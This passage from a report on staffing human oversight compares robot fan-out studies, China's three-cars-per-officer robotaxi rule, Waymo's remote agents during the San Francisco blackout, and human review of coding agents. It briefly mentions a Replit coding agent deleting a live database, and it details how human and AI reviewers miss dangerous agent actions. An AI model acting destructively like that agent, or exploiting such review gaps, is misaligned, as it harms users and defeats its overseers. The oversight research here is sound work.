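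In the nine-minute example, a supervisor who trusted each robot for only four minutes would return to it twice as often as necessary and, by the simple equation, could manage five robots instead of ten. A supervisor who trusted each robot for 15 minutes would leave it idle for six minutes. Both losses come from the person's judgement, so a company that improved its software might see no gain in fan-out until its supervisors learned to rely on it.

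*A Human Multi-Agent Teaming Testbed* (Perkins, Sevil and Johnson, 2025) describes a simulation that can separate the two times. The player sends robots around an escape room to collect keys and open locks, and must say how long each robot will manage alone. The player cannot watch the robots continuously, so the simulation can record how much time goes to each one. A follow-up study, *Investigating the Role of Uncertainty in Scalability of Human Multi-Robot Teams* (2025), again found the new model more accurate than two older ones, this time in a new test setting with more uncertainty.

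*Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control*, an earlier thesis by Mau (2007), appears to contradict these findings. It found that the largest workable team was always at least as big as the fan-out equation predicted. The disagreement is partly about what "workable" means. In the finite-source model, ten robots leave the supervisor idle for a sixth of the time. Adding an eleventh raises the average number of robots working from 7.5 to 7.9, but lengthens each robot's wait from 2 minutes to 2.5. The longer wait may be acceptable to a company surveying fields but not to one whose cars stop in traffic. Mau's result also comes from mathematics and simulation, whereas Perkins and colleagues measured how people behaved, including their habit of checking too soon or too late.

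### One commander and a hundred vehicles

All these equations assume that a person deals with one robot at a time, a limit that group commands can remove. *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams* (Perkins, 2025), the dissertation behind the new model, reports three experiments and concludes that very large teams need group commands. With these commands, the operator can see less of each robot and has less control over it.

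The largest field test of group commands described here was part of OFFSET, a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. At its final exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021, a commander in a virtual-reality headset directed drones and small ground robots through a mock town. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) firmly concludes that one person can. Another team used the same exercise to test whether one operator could command more than 150 vehicles, according to *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023).

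On the day official visitors came to watch, the commander had 91 real vehicles and launched them with a prepared plan of eight commands. Each command sent out several vehicles, which found their own routes. Later in the shift, the team added 30 virtual vehicles, and the commander deployed 103 different vehicles in all. The largest fleet in the exercise had 200 vehicles, 60 of them virtual, but two commanders shared that shift. In Mobility Engineering's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles*, Adams compares the commander to a quarterback who picks a play and makes small adjustments to it.

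Adams and colleagues estimated the commander's workload every five seconds from heart rate, breathing, posture, speech and background noise. An algorithm trained on an earlier laboratory task turned these measurements into a score, and 60 or more counted as overload. About 3% of the usable estimates over 12 shifts (377 of 12,181) were in overload. On the day of the official visit, the longest continuous period of overload lasted 3 minutes and 35 seconds.

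The commander was busier than average during the 35 minutes when visitors were watching. The commander tried to keep as many vehicles moving as possible, and 16% of the estimates were in overload. Much of the extra work came from vehicles that blocked one another near the launch area. Normally the commander would have waited for them to resolve the blockage themselves. Waiting is reasonable if the stopped vehicles are safe, as with a drone hovering over a car park, but a robotaxi stopped on a railway crossing needs help immediately.

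The 3% figure could be wrong in either direction. Stress seems to have raised the scores, because it affects heart rate and breathing even in someone who is sitting still. On the other hand, the headset left no room for an eye tracker, so Adams and colleagues used an average from an earlier model for visual workload. That average cannot show peaks in visual work, which one of the two commanders thought was the largest part of the job. More importantly, the score measures how hard the commander was working and does not count what the commander missed.

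Other team members were also on duty to watch for safety problems in the field, run the system that passed on commands, and change the drones' batteries. One walked through the launch area to revive drones that simulated enemies had disabled, and the experimenter relayed radio messages. A ratio of one commander to a hundred vehicles therefore leaves out much of the human work, as a robotaxi company's ratio would if it left out the staff who recover stranded cars.

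Both commanders had helped develop the system and had worked on it for four years. The vehicles cost between about $750 and $3,900 each, and many were expected to be put out of action during the exercise. The study is good evidence that one skilled person can direct a large group towards a shared goal. It is much weaker evidence that one person could supervise a hundred cars carrying different passengers to different places, any of which may need a prompt answer about its own situation.

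### When there is too little to do

A supervisor can also fail from having too little to do. *Improving Human Performance Using Mixed Granularity of Control in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction* (2019) describes an "out-of-the-loop" problem, in which people who are barely involved in a task lose track of its state and perform badly when they are needed. This could be the usual situation for a remote safety officer supervising three cars that seldom need help.

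The multi-robot experiments provide only limited evidence about such a shift. In *From One to Many* (2024), people felt that time passed more slowly with one active robot than with several, and adding further robots made no clear difference. Their estimates of how many minutes had passed did not change. The sessions lasted only one, three or five minutes, and feeling that time drags is weak evidence that someone would miss an emergency. The DARPA exercise provides no evidence on this question, because the commanders' workload never fell low enough to count as underload.

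In Crandall and Cummings's maze experiment, people supervising two robots had time to spare and overrode robots that might have done as well alone. This suggests that a supervisor with too little to do could cause harm by intervening too often, as well as by missing problems.

If low workload makes people miss things, a strict fixed minimum could make supervision worse by leaving each supervisor with less to do. The danger is greatest for supervisors who must watch continuously. Someone who only answers calls can rely on an alarm, provided the car detects that it is in trouble. A company might give its officers other duties to keep them alert, but those duties would compete with calls for their attention. Short experiments with busy participants cannot show which arrangement is safer.

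### From mazes to remote operations centres

Few of these experiments resemble the work of a robotaxi's remote officer. Perkins and colleagues list 17 earlier experimental set-ups and classify the human's role in each. The person responded to requests for help from stuck robots in only three. In the rest, people planned the mission or handed out tasks, so they could decide when to deal with each robot. An officer who answers calls cannot choose when to respond, and may have to understand an unfamiliar street within seconds.

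The simulated robots were more reliable than real ones. Olsen and Wood's never crashed, and Crandall and Cummings's always had exact position data. Olsen and Wood expected real hazards to make people trust robots less and interrupt them more, which would lower the fan-out. Practice might raise it again, since an officer with a year's experience should know better than a student with half an hour's training when a car can drive without help. But the students were competing for prizes in sessions of two hours at most, so they may have been more alert and motivated than an officer at the end of a night shift.

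The number of robots also usually stayed the same throughout a session. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026) studies sudden changes in that number, which happen when robots fail or join a mission. A remote officer faces a similar change when a colleague takes a break and hands over three more cars.

*Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) reports that fan-out did not plateau in some tasks with large swarms of simple robots. Miller, Adams and colleagues (2021) warned in *Human Factors Issues and Challenges In Research on ‘Many-Agent’ Control Applications* that organisations were rushing to deploy systems of 50 or more robots while real-world research on them was still scarce.

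The experiments give good reasons to expect the right ratio to vary with the software, the operator's screen and street conditions. They do not support choosing a ratio of one to three over one to four or one to six for robotaxis. To compare those ratios, researchers would need to give trained officers realistic calls over whole shifts, with long quiet periods and an occasional surge, and count late or wrong answers.

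## Operating records of driverless cars and drones

Robotaxi companies hold much of the evidence that the laboratory experiments could not provide. They log requests for help and remote workers' answers over whole shifts in real traffic, but publish very little of this data. Outsiders have to rely on a Chinese staffing rule, the letters that seven American companies sent to a senator in early 2026, and filings about one evening in San Francisco when requests for help came in faster than staff could answer them.

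### China's limit of three cars per officer

Under the Chinese guidelines of November 2023, a taxi may run with nobody inside only if it is fully autonomous, stays within a designated area and has the city government's approval. Less capable self-driving taxis must carry a safety officer.

The Chinese Ministry of Transport's guidelines require at least one remote officer for every three cars, but give no evidence for this ratio, such as a trial, accident record or workload study. They also set no time limit for an officer to respond. They do require operators to send the authorities live data on their cars, including location, faults and any remote commands. Officials could use this data to work out how often the officers act and whether three cars keep them busy.

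The guidelines provide no procedure for loosening the ratio, and it is unclear whether any city has done so anyway. The guidelines may not be final. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology had found no final version when it translated the trial version in October 2025.

Operators may already exceed China's limit of three vehicles per officer. Wong, in *China's robotaxis are creating a new kind of desk job*, cites a Goldman Sachs estimate of six vehicles per remote worker today and 26 by 2035, but does not specify whether it covers China or the world, or whether it counts staff on duty or on the payroll. Goldman's analysts expect China to have 3.1 million robotaxis by 2035. If the limit stayed and all of them were running, they would require more than a million officers on duty at once, compared with about 120,000 at one for every 26 vehicles.

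A count of remote staff can also combine different jobs. The guidelines require safety officers to be able to take control of a car in an emergency, but employees of the Chinese company Pony.ai told Wong that they only send instructions, which the car carries out. They also call passengers about unfastened seat belts and forgotten earphones. Pony.ai's cars used to stop behind a parked vehicle and wait for guidance. They can now usually drive round it, but passengers still need help. When concerts in Guangzhou filled the cars with first-time riders in May 2026, many pressed the help button to ask where to put their luggage or whether they could change their destination. A load-based rule that counted only requests from the cars would leave out this work.

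The Chinese ratio did not prevent a mass breakdown. On 31 March 2026, a system failure stalled nearly 100 of Baidu's robotaxis in Wuhan, and a regulatory pause followed, according to Caixin Global's *China robotaxi firms expand fleets despite regulatory pause* (2026). If Baidu was following the guidelines, it had at least 33 officers for those cars. They could have cleared the streets quickly if they could restart the cars remotely, but they could have done little if the failure had also cut their connection to the cars.

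### Waymo's seventy agents

In a letter to Senator Edward Markey (2026), the American robotaxi company Waymo reported having about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide at any given time and a fleet of more than 3,000 vehicles, or roughly 43 vehicles per agent. At China's ratio of one person to three vehicles, the same fleet would need about 1,000 people on duty.

The fourteenfold difference in cars per person does not measure the difference in workload between Waymo's agents and Chinese officers, because Waymo's agents answer requests and do not watch the cars. An agent typically deals with a request in seconds, then takes the next one from any vehicle. The fleet figure also includes cars that are charging or parked, so there are fewer than 43 active cars per agent. The 70 agents do not include a separate Waymo team that helps passengers remotely, which is part of the same job at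 Pony.ai.

Waymo's system sends each request only to an agent certified to handle it. The Event Response Team, whose members are the most experienced agents and all work in the United States, handles collisions, contact with the police and towing. About half of all agents work in the United States and the other half in the Philippines. If the agents on duty are split the same way, at most about 35 could be available at any moment to handle collisions across the whole fleet.

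Waymo plans its staffing by city, time of day and expected trips and mileage. It told Markey that requests per mile had fallen as its software improved, and that staffing would change accordingly. This is load-based staffing, except that Waymo chooses the measure and keeps the measurements private.

The letter allows a rough estimate of the most time agents could spend on each trip. Waymo provides more than 400,000 trips a week, or about 2,400 an hour. Seventy agents have a combined 4,200 minutes of working time each hour, so they can spend at most an average of one and three-quarter minutes on each trip, or about 11 seconds on each of the 4 million miles the cars drive each week. The true figure must be lower, since cars would wait in a long queue if agents were busy every minute, but outsiders cannot tell whether it is half the maximum or a hundredth of it.

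Even the number of requests would not be enough to show how many agents are needed, because Waymo's cars resolve the vast majority of requests before an agent answers, as if most callers to a call centre hung up while on hold. Waits are therefore shorter than the Erlang formula would predict from the same number of requests, as long as the cars can carry on without an answer.

### What the companies withheld

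Senator Edward J. Markey also wrote to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla and Zoox. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, his office's report, states that all seven companies, including Waymo, refused to disclose how often remote staff intervene. Without that figure, outsiders cannot judge whether Waymo's 70 agents are too few.

May Mobility argued that the numbers could be misleading because the industry has no standard way of measuring interventions. The objection is fair, since one company might count every request and another only those that a person answers. A regulator could solve this by defining "intervention", as the California Public Utilities Commission has done for stoppages.

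Motional disclosed a trend, but only as a share of its remote interactions. In 2022, about 90% of them helped cars past unusual stationary obstacles, and now about 6% do. If the number of other interactions had stayed constant, the total would have fallen by nearly 90%. But the share could also have fallen because other kinds of request increased.

Zoox told Markey that it monitors the utilisation of its remote staff in real time. When they become too busy, it can put fewer robotaxis into service, bring in more staff or transfer work to another centre. A load-based rule would require this measurement, which at least one company already collects.

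Several companies were more willing to discuss latency, the time a signal takes to travel between car and agent. They reported averages from about 100 to 300 milliseconds, a spread that Markey's office treats as a serious risk. It would be a serious risk if staff steered cars remotely, which Tesla allows as a last resort at up to 10 miles an hour. For an agent who only answers questions, a quarter of a second matters much less than the wait for someone to become free. Waymo described the average time from request to answer as "a matter of seconds", which gives little indication of how long answers take in the worst hour of the year.

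The letters also show that a staffing ratio doesn't account for how long each supervisor has been working. Aurora's remote staff, who support driverless trucks, work 12-hour shifts with breaks. May Mobility's staff work shifts of less than eight hours and take a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked.

Waymo's programme passed an outside audit in 2025. TÜV SÜD examined training and daily operations and confirmed that staff were providing remote assistance, not driving the cars remotely. Waymo did not describe any test of whether its staffing could cope with a surge, and a real surge occurred that December.

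### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many of its traffic lights. Waymo (2026) described what happened to its cars in a filing with the Public Utilities Commission. The city gave its own account in the *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (SFMTA, 2026).

Waymo programmed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but a car may first request confirmation from a human agent that it is safe to cross. The car waits for the answer, which usually comes promptly on an ordinary day.

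| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 pm | Some traffic lights are already dark, but Waymo's cars have no notable trouble crossing |
| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reach the electrical substation where the power cut began and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
| 3:00 pm | Waymo begins returning cars to its depot because some of its own sites have lost power |
| 5:00 pm | Requests for confirmation rise far above normal, and answers slow down |
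| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out, meets a disabled Waymo car and arrives 40 minutes late |
| 5:32 pm | Fire crews set out for a building fire, and a Waymo car blocks one of them |
| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6:00–8:00 pm | The city receives more reports of trouble than at any other time that day |

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of Waymo's cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops that met the commission's definition of a stoppage, in which a car stands for at least two minutes and cannot proceed without outside help. Together the cars stood still for at least 53 hours. Waymo notes that some stops had other causes, such as congestion or erratic drivers. Over 96% ended when the car drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve the rest. At least 63 cases needed manual retrieval, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. (SFCTA also mentions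 more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, which seems to confuse stops with cars.)

The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, Waymo's cars blocked public transport, delaying one transit vehicle by 41 minutes. The city counted at least four incidents in which first responders moved cars, while Waymo knew of two. SFMTA believes its figures are too low because staff were dealing with the emergency and had little time to record what the cars did.

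Waymo's hotline for first responders also had delays. Emergency dispatchers called it 31 times that afternoon and evening, and one spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold, on a day when the emergency number received about 40% more calls than average. The hotline had also failed on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers made five calls lasting 38 minutes in total and Waymo did not address the problem until the mayor sent a text. A ratio of remote agents to cars could leave out the people who answer this hotline.

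When the crews who retrieve stranded robotaxis are slow, police and firefighters do the work without pay from the company, just when their own workload is highest. At a hearing in March 2026, Waymo and city officials agreed that the company relied too much on police and firefighters. Waymo declined at the hearing to give its ratio of remote operators to cars or say when it would have more capacity.

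### More staff, fewer requests or a better place to stop

Waymo has not disclosed how many requests came in that evening or how long they waited, as the San Francisco Taxi Workers Alliance (2026) complained to the commission. Outsiders therefore cannot calculate how many more agents would have prevented the backlog.

A rough estimate suggests that Waymo may have had enough agents overall. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to the company's *Autonomously navigating the real world*. Even if every crossing had required 30 seconds of an agent's time and half the requests had come in a single hour, about 29 agents could have handled them. Waymo had about 70 agents on duty two months later, although they also served other cities. The problem may instead have been that requests took much longer than usual, that cars sent repeated requests, or that few agents were both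 free and certified to answer.

The way Waymo handled the queue may also have made the delays worse. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, speculates that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests could cause longer delays than a staff shortage would by itself. Some cars were also blocking others, so agents may have needed to free them in a particular order. Moreover, a car waiting for confirmation at a dark junction could not resolve its own request in the way that most cars do on an ordinary day. It kept its place in the queue until an agent answered. (A car that is waiting also makes fewer new requests, as in the finite-source model, so even the undisclosed number of requests might understate the problem.)

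More agents on every shift would have shortened the queue if they had the right certification, but they would have little to do on most days. Reserve staff would cost less, if they could start in time. Waymo suspended its service 55 minutes after requests surged, so an agent called in when requests surged who needed an hour to reach a desk would have been too late. But the first lights had gone out five hours before the surge, which left time to call people in. Waymo has since set up an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals.

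Taking cars out of service did not solve the problem quickly. The city received most reports after Waymo had suspended rides, perhaps because cars heading to a parking place or depot still had to cross dark junctions. Suspending rides earlier, while agents could still answer promptly, would probably have worked better.

Reducing the number of confirmation requests from the cars would have dealt with the cause directly. Waymo introduced these checks as a precaution when its service was smaller, and kept them as the fleet grew. It can now mark an area as blacked out, which gives cars there more information, so they request confirmation less often. This removes some human checks, so it is safe only if the software handles dark junctions well. The taxi drivers' filing quotes a witness who saw Waymo's cars "running through intersections" during the power cut. The change would also do little after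 an earthquake, when the cars might instead send requests about collapsed roads or evacuation routes.

A better safe fallback would help in more kinds of emergency. According to Smith, a car that pauses in a live traffic lane arguably should not count as able to drive without human backup. Aurora requires its trucks to be safe even if nobody answers, for example by pulling off the freeway. Waymo told Markey that a car that loses contact with its agents can keep driving until it finds an appropriate place to pull over. On 20 December contact apparently held, but the answers came late, and some cars stayed at the junction. Waymo could set a time limit after which a car still waiting for an answer acts as if it had lost contact. This would work best before the streets filled up, since a car in gridlock may have nowhere to go.

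During a hailstorm in Beijing in September 2025, Pony.ai's cars moved to the side of the road by themselves. An operator then checked each car and called the passengers still inside, which took several hours and was "tense and incredibly busy". The fallback made this surge of work less urgent, because a passenger in a parked car could wait longer than an ambulance blocked by a stopped one. This is one employee's account and includes no figures for how long passengers waited.

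Remote driving could free a car that is already stuck, but it would take an agent's full attention. Waymo has a tool that prompts a stopped car to move a short distance at two miles an hour, but the company had never used it outside training when it wrote to Markey. Waymo built the tool to get cars onto the shoulder of a fast road, so it might not have helped at a city junction.

In San Francisco that evening, fewer requests from the cars would probably have helped most. For other kinds of emergency, improving the fallback is the safer choice, because it does not depend on engineers foreseeing what requests the cars would send. Extra people would have been most useful on the first responders' hotline and in the retrieval crews, because the software could not do that work.

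### A prompt answer that was wrong

None of these remedies helps when an agent answers promptly but incorrectly. Markey's office cites a U.S. National Transportation Safety Board investigation into a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus while the bus's stop sign was extended. The car had relied on incorrect information from a remote agent.

Doubling the number of agents would have helped only if a second agent had checked the first one's answer, which would have doubled the staff time for each request. Even putting a supervisor in every car does not guarantee that they pay attention. The supervisor in an Uber test car was not paying attention when the car struck and killed a pedestrian in 2018.

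The case also weakens all seven companies' assurance to Markey that their software would ignore dangerous advice. A car can reject a suggested path if its sensors detect a cyclist in the way. It is less able to reject a wrong answer about what its sensors are detecting, because the software requests help when it cannot interpret the scene with confidence. Markey's office says the agent may have had no American driving licence or may have been looking at outdated images, but gives no evidence for either.

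Waymo measures its agents' correctness as well as their handling time, and it immediately decertifies an agent who makes a mistake. Tesla audits a random selection of help requests. Neither company gave Markey an error rate.

### Rules with a fixed number and rules that ask for proof

China requires robotaxi operators to meet a fixed supervision ratio and provide some proof of capacity. They must write a safety plan that covers staffing and emergencies, have it professionally reviewed, and submit it to the local authorities with a risk assessment. From July 2027, a mandatory national standard will also set safety requirements for automated driving systems, according to Newsgd's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems*.

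In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) regulates autonomous vehicles, and the Public Utilities Commission regulates passenger services. Driverless pilot services must meet the DMV's requirements for remote operators, which include training (Baker, 2026, *Track 1A Decision*). Waymo operates with 43 vehicles per agent, which suggests that California does not enforce a ratio close to China's.

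After the blackout, San Francisco asked the commission for something closer to validated staffing. It wanted each company to write an emergency plan based on the size of its fleet and its cars' performance in past emergencies, then test the plan in exercises with city agencies. The taxi drivers asked instead for a limit on the number of driverless cars, which would reduce the workload and let the companies decide how many staff to use. In September 2026, Commissioner Baker published a proposed decision that covers permits, exemptions, airports and purpose-built vehicles, but not remote staffing. The commission could vote on it from 8 October.

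Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving requires a "technical supervisor", a person who can switch a vehicle off remotely and approve manoeuvres it proposes. The vehicle must also be able to reach a safe stop by itself. The law does not set how many vehicles one person may supervise, so the operator must provide enough staff for these duties.

American drone law started from a stricter ratio than China's. Part 107, the federal rule for small drones, allows a person to act as remote pilot for only one aircraft at a time. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can waive this limit if an applicant shows that the flights would still be safe.

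The FAA's 2025 proposal for flights beyond the pilot's line of sight, known as Part 108, would drop the universal limit of one drone per person, rely on highly automated aircraft and give the operating company more of the responsibility. Regulators can relax such limits more easily for drones than for cars if the drones can return to base or land safely when no operator responds, because a car that stops in a junction still blocks traffic.

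## Human review of software agents and AI decisions

Software agents, programs that plan and carry out tasks with little human involvement, are much harder to count than robotaxis, so it is unclear what a ratio of supervisors to agents would mean. Most of the field evidence on how people supervise agents comes from programming, where companies already record who reviewed which change.

### Counting software agents

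Agents often run only briefly, so the number running could change a great deal from one minute to the next. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the median stretch of work lasts about 45 seconds, according to jc-aiwiki, a website that summarises a study Anthropic published in February 2026. The very longest stretches grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

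Agents can also create other agents. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI agent broadly enough to include agents that other agents create, as well as a system of several agents acting together. A main agent that gives parts of its job to nine sub-agents could therefore count as one agent (the system), ten (the individual agents) or eleven (both). The EU AI Act does not settle how to count them, because it regulates AI systems and does not define "agent" (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026, *AI Agents Under EU Law*).

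The evaluation organisation METR counted roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents in a single security test in July 2026. At one supervisor for every three agents, a company would have needed about 400 people to supervise them.

Even a reliable count would give very different agents equal weight. An agent that can only search a company's documents can do limited damage, while a coding agent made by Replit deleted a live database. Nannini and colleagues argue that an agent's legal obligations depend on the field it works in, the actions it takes and whose rights they affect. For example, an agent that ranks job applicants is high-risk under the Act, but one that summarises research usually is not.

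A regulator could count something other than agents. Suppose five people supervise a company's agents for an hour. In that time, the company starts 400 agents that run for an average of three minutes each, so about 20 are running at any moment.

| What the company counts | Total | Per supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Agents running at a given moment | 20 | 4 |
| Agents started during the hour | 400 | 80 |
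| Actions | 6,000 | 1,200 |
| Requests for approval | 300 | 60 |
| Irreversible actions | 15 | 3 |
| Minutes of review | 240 | 48 |

If each agent passed half its work to a sub-agent, the number of agents started would double, but the supervisors' work could stay the same. Counting actions avoids this problem but gives reading a file the same weight as deleting one. Counting requests for approval reflects supervisors' work more closely, although the company decides when an agent must ask.

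Irreversible actions are a better guide to possible harm. A regulator could list them, such as payments, deletions and messages to outsiders, and compare the list with the company's logs. Minutes of review are the best guide to staffing, since 48 minutes of review per hour means a supervisor is 80% utilised, but the minutes also fall when reviewers rush. A workable rule would probably use irreversible actions to decide what people must review, use minutes of review to decide how many people to employ, and include some test of review quality.

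### How developers supervise coding agents

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025. The developers did much of their supervision before an agent started work. They wrote standing instructions, listed things the agent must never delete, drafted a plan with it, and split large jobs into small ones that they could test separately. They rarely watched an agent while it ran, perhaps partly because small jobs finish quickly and it is easier to wait for the result. A rule requiring one person on duty for every few running agents would therefore miss much of the supervision that developers do.

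The developers talked most about reviewing the finished work, which was slow because they had not written the code themselves. One who wanted to change something as small as a font size spent "quite a bit of time" working out how the code was organised. They also had to start the review again after each correction, because an agent asked to fix one mistake might change code elsewhere. A developer who sends a draft back three times may have to read it four times, so the number of finished tasks is a poor measure of review work.

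The developers reviewed more carefully when more was at stake. One read and approved every line of code that would go into a larger system, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. Many also took shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent had followed its plan or that code was correct if it passed its tests. The interviews do not show how many errors were missed because of these shortcuts. Twelve of the 17 developers and all three researchers worked at Microsoft. Most of the developers had years of programming experience, and Dhanorkar and colleagues expect less experienced users to find supervision harder.

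Anthropic's February study of millions of interactions found that users supervise Claude Code differently as they gain experience. New users let it act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with at least 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But the rate at which users interrupted the agent also rose with experience, from 5% to about 9%. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes experienced users as letting the agent work alone but stepping in when something seems unusual.

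Users may interrupt more often simply because they have turned off approvals and can no longer stop a bad step by refusing it. The increase in automatic approval is also ambiguous. According to The Greek Courier's repost of the study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), manual approval was the default at the time, so some users may only have been changing the settings to suit themselves. Neither figure shows whether users interrupted in time to prevent harm.

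### More code for each reviewer

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers a goal of doubling their output with AI within a year. The company measured output in pull requests, proposed changes that colleagues can review before they become part of the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, output per developer had doubled and the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-written.

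| Share of pull requests with | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Pull requests rose to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load doubled. Judging from the totals, the number of active developers also grew by about half, so the ratio of reviewers to developers barely changed. A rule requiring a fixed ratio would not have detected the increased load.

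The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout the period, while approvals without a comment roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have had limited capacity for careful review, and to have approved the extra pull requests quickly or left them unreviewed. The number of pull requests that no human reviewed rose about ninefold, based on these figures. To keep commenting on 39% of all pull requests at the same pace per reviewer, the company would have needed about twice as many reviewers. It may have needed even more, because the median pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61.

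The evidence on whether the code got worse is less clear. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, which He and colleagues take as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. They acknowledge that this measure misses undiscovered defects, outages and code that is hard to maintain. Bug fixes per developer rose to 2.6 times their earlier level, compared with 1.8 times for pull requests as a whole. The researchers could not tell whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones in AI-written code. The review figures also come from a simple before-and-after comparison at one company with generous AI budgets, so other changes there may have contributed.

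Public code shows a similar but less certain pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines projects from 224 AI organisations and finds that the human review rate for AI-written pull requests was typically about eight percentage points lower than for other pull requests. The rate was lower still for what it calls "fleet operators", apparently developers who run many agents at once. It fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%, but only to about 40% in a fixed set of active projects, so around half of the fall may come from changes in which projects the sample included.

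*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that 61% of 33,596 agent-written pull requests in popular projects had no recorded review. Agents wrote 72% of the review comments. Someone may have read the changes that had no recorded review without leaving a comment, so the share that nobody checked could be much lower than 61%.

### How many errors reviewers catch

The studies so far measure how much people reviewed, but people can review a lot and still catch few errors. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission requests, and suggests that manual review can become a habit. But most requests are probably harmless, and if only one in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of all requests. The approval rate therefore cannot distinguish good reviewers from bad ones without information about which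 requests were dangerous.

The blog Hyrax reports a test that met this condition. Human testers blocked 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while an automated classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers blocked about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Turan's model of reviewer fatigue assumes that even an exhausted reviewer catches 20%, which is more than these testers caught early in a session.

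If these figures are right, extra reviewers would not help much with this kind of task. Two people who each caught 13.6% independently would together catch about 25%, and it would take about 15 such reviewers to match the classifier. Limiting the number of prompts each person reviews would keep them closer to their early performance, but they would still miss about five in six dangerous commands.

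The comparison calls for caution, partly because Anthropic has a commercial interest in it. Anthropic reports that automatic review matched or beat manual review on every measure it tested, and it was making automatic review the default for several of its own plans. A catch rate is also incomplete without a false alarm rate, since a classifier that blocked everything would catch every dangerous command. Finally, the result applies to a stream of small requests, which may be the worst format for human attention. Anthropic warns of "approval fatigue" in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

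People may review agents better when they make fewer, larger decisions. Hyrax reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes and infers that they read plans carefully. Users may also reject sound plans because they want something else, so the figure doesn't measure how often they catch bad plans. Still, the finding is consistent with the interviews, in which developers put effort into planning to avoid repairs later. A company might get more safety by having one person spend ten minutes on a plan than by having them approve 50 commands.

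Reviewers may also get worse at supervising over months or years. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that long use of automation erodes the skills people need to supervise it. If they are right, a company could keep the same number of reviewers for years and still catch fewer errors. They recommend that companies rotate reviewers, train them to notice fatigue and help them keep their skills. Theirs is a position paper, and some of its evidence about coding agents comes from the interview study, which Passi also co-wrote.

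### Two people for each biometric match

Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act requires two people to separately verify and confirm a match made by a remote biometric identification system, such as one that identifies faces in camera footage. Both must have the necessary competence, training and authority. EU or national law can waive the second check as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum. Remote identification is especially useful in these fields, so the exception could remove the check from many of the cases that matter most.

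The rule does not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026, postponed the Act's high-risk duties, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. For listed uses such as biometric identification, the duties will apply from 2 December 2027.

The word "separately" is essential. Suppose each reviewer misses 20% of false matches. The pair will miss only 4% if their errors are independent, but still 20%, at twice the cost, if the second reviewer simply agrees with the first. The same problem can arise when two nurses check a medicine before giving it to a patient, if one reads out the dose and the other just nods.

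Two reviewers working separately can make the same mistake because both start from the face match the system proposed. Mitchell and colleagues call this anchoring, in which people are more likely to agree with an AI's decision if they see it before forming their own. An organisation could reduce the effect by giving each reviewer several faces to compare, without marking the system's choice or revealing the other reviewer's answer. This would take longer, and counting the reviewers would not show whether the organisation had done it.

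Replacing one reviewer with a second AI does not guarantee independence either. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* cites a study of more than 350 language models, which found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. An AI reviewer that catches 90% of a typical sample of errors may catch a much smaller share of the errors made by a model similar to itself. This matters for the software company, where automated reviews became more common than human ones while AI was writing most of the code.

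### Limits on each reviewer's load

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* includes a maximum review load, which is an alternative to a headcount. The Gradient Institute, a research organisation, prepared this guidance for the Australian government's industry department, and it has no legal force.

Under the proposal, a company first sorts actions by risk. Software can handle low-risk, reversible actions. People review actions that are irreversible or unusual, that are likely to have serious effects, that affect outsiders, or about which the system has low confidence. The company then sets each reviewer's limit for each risk level and period. It also tracks how long requests have been waiting, how many each reviewer approves per hour, how long they spend on each one, and how often they overrule the agent or refer a case to someone else.

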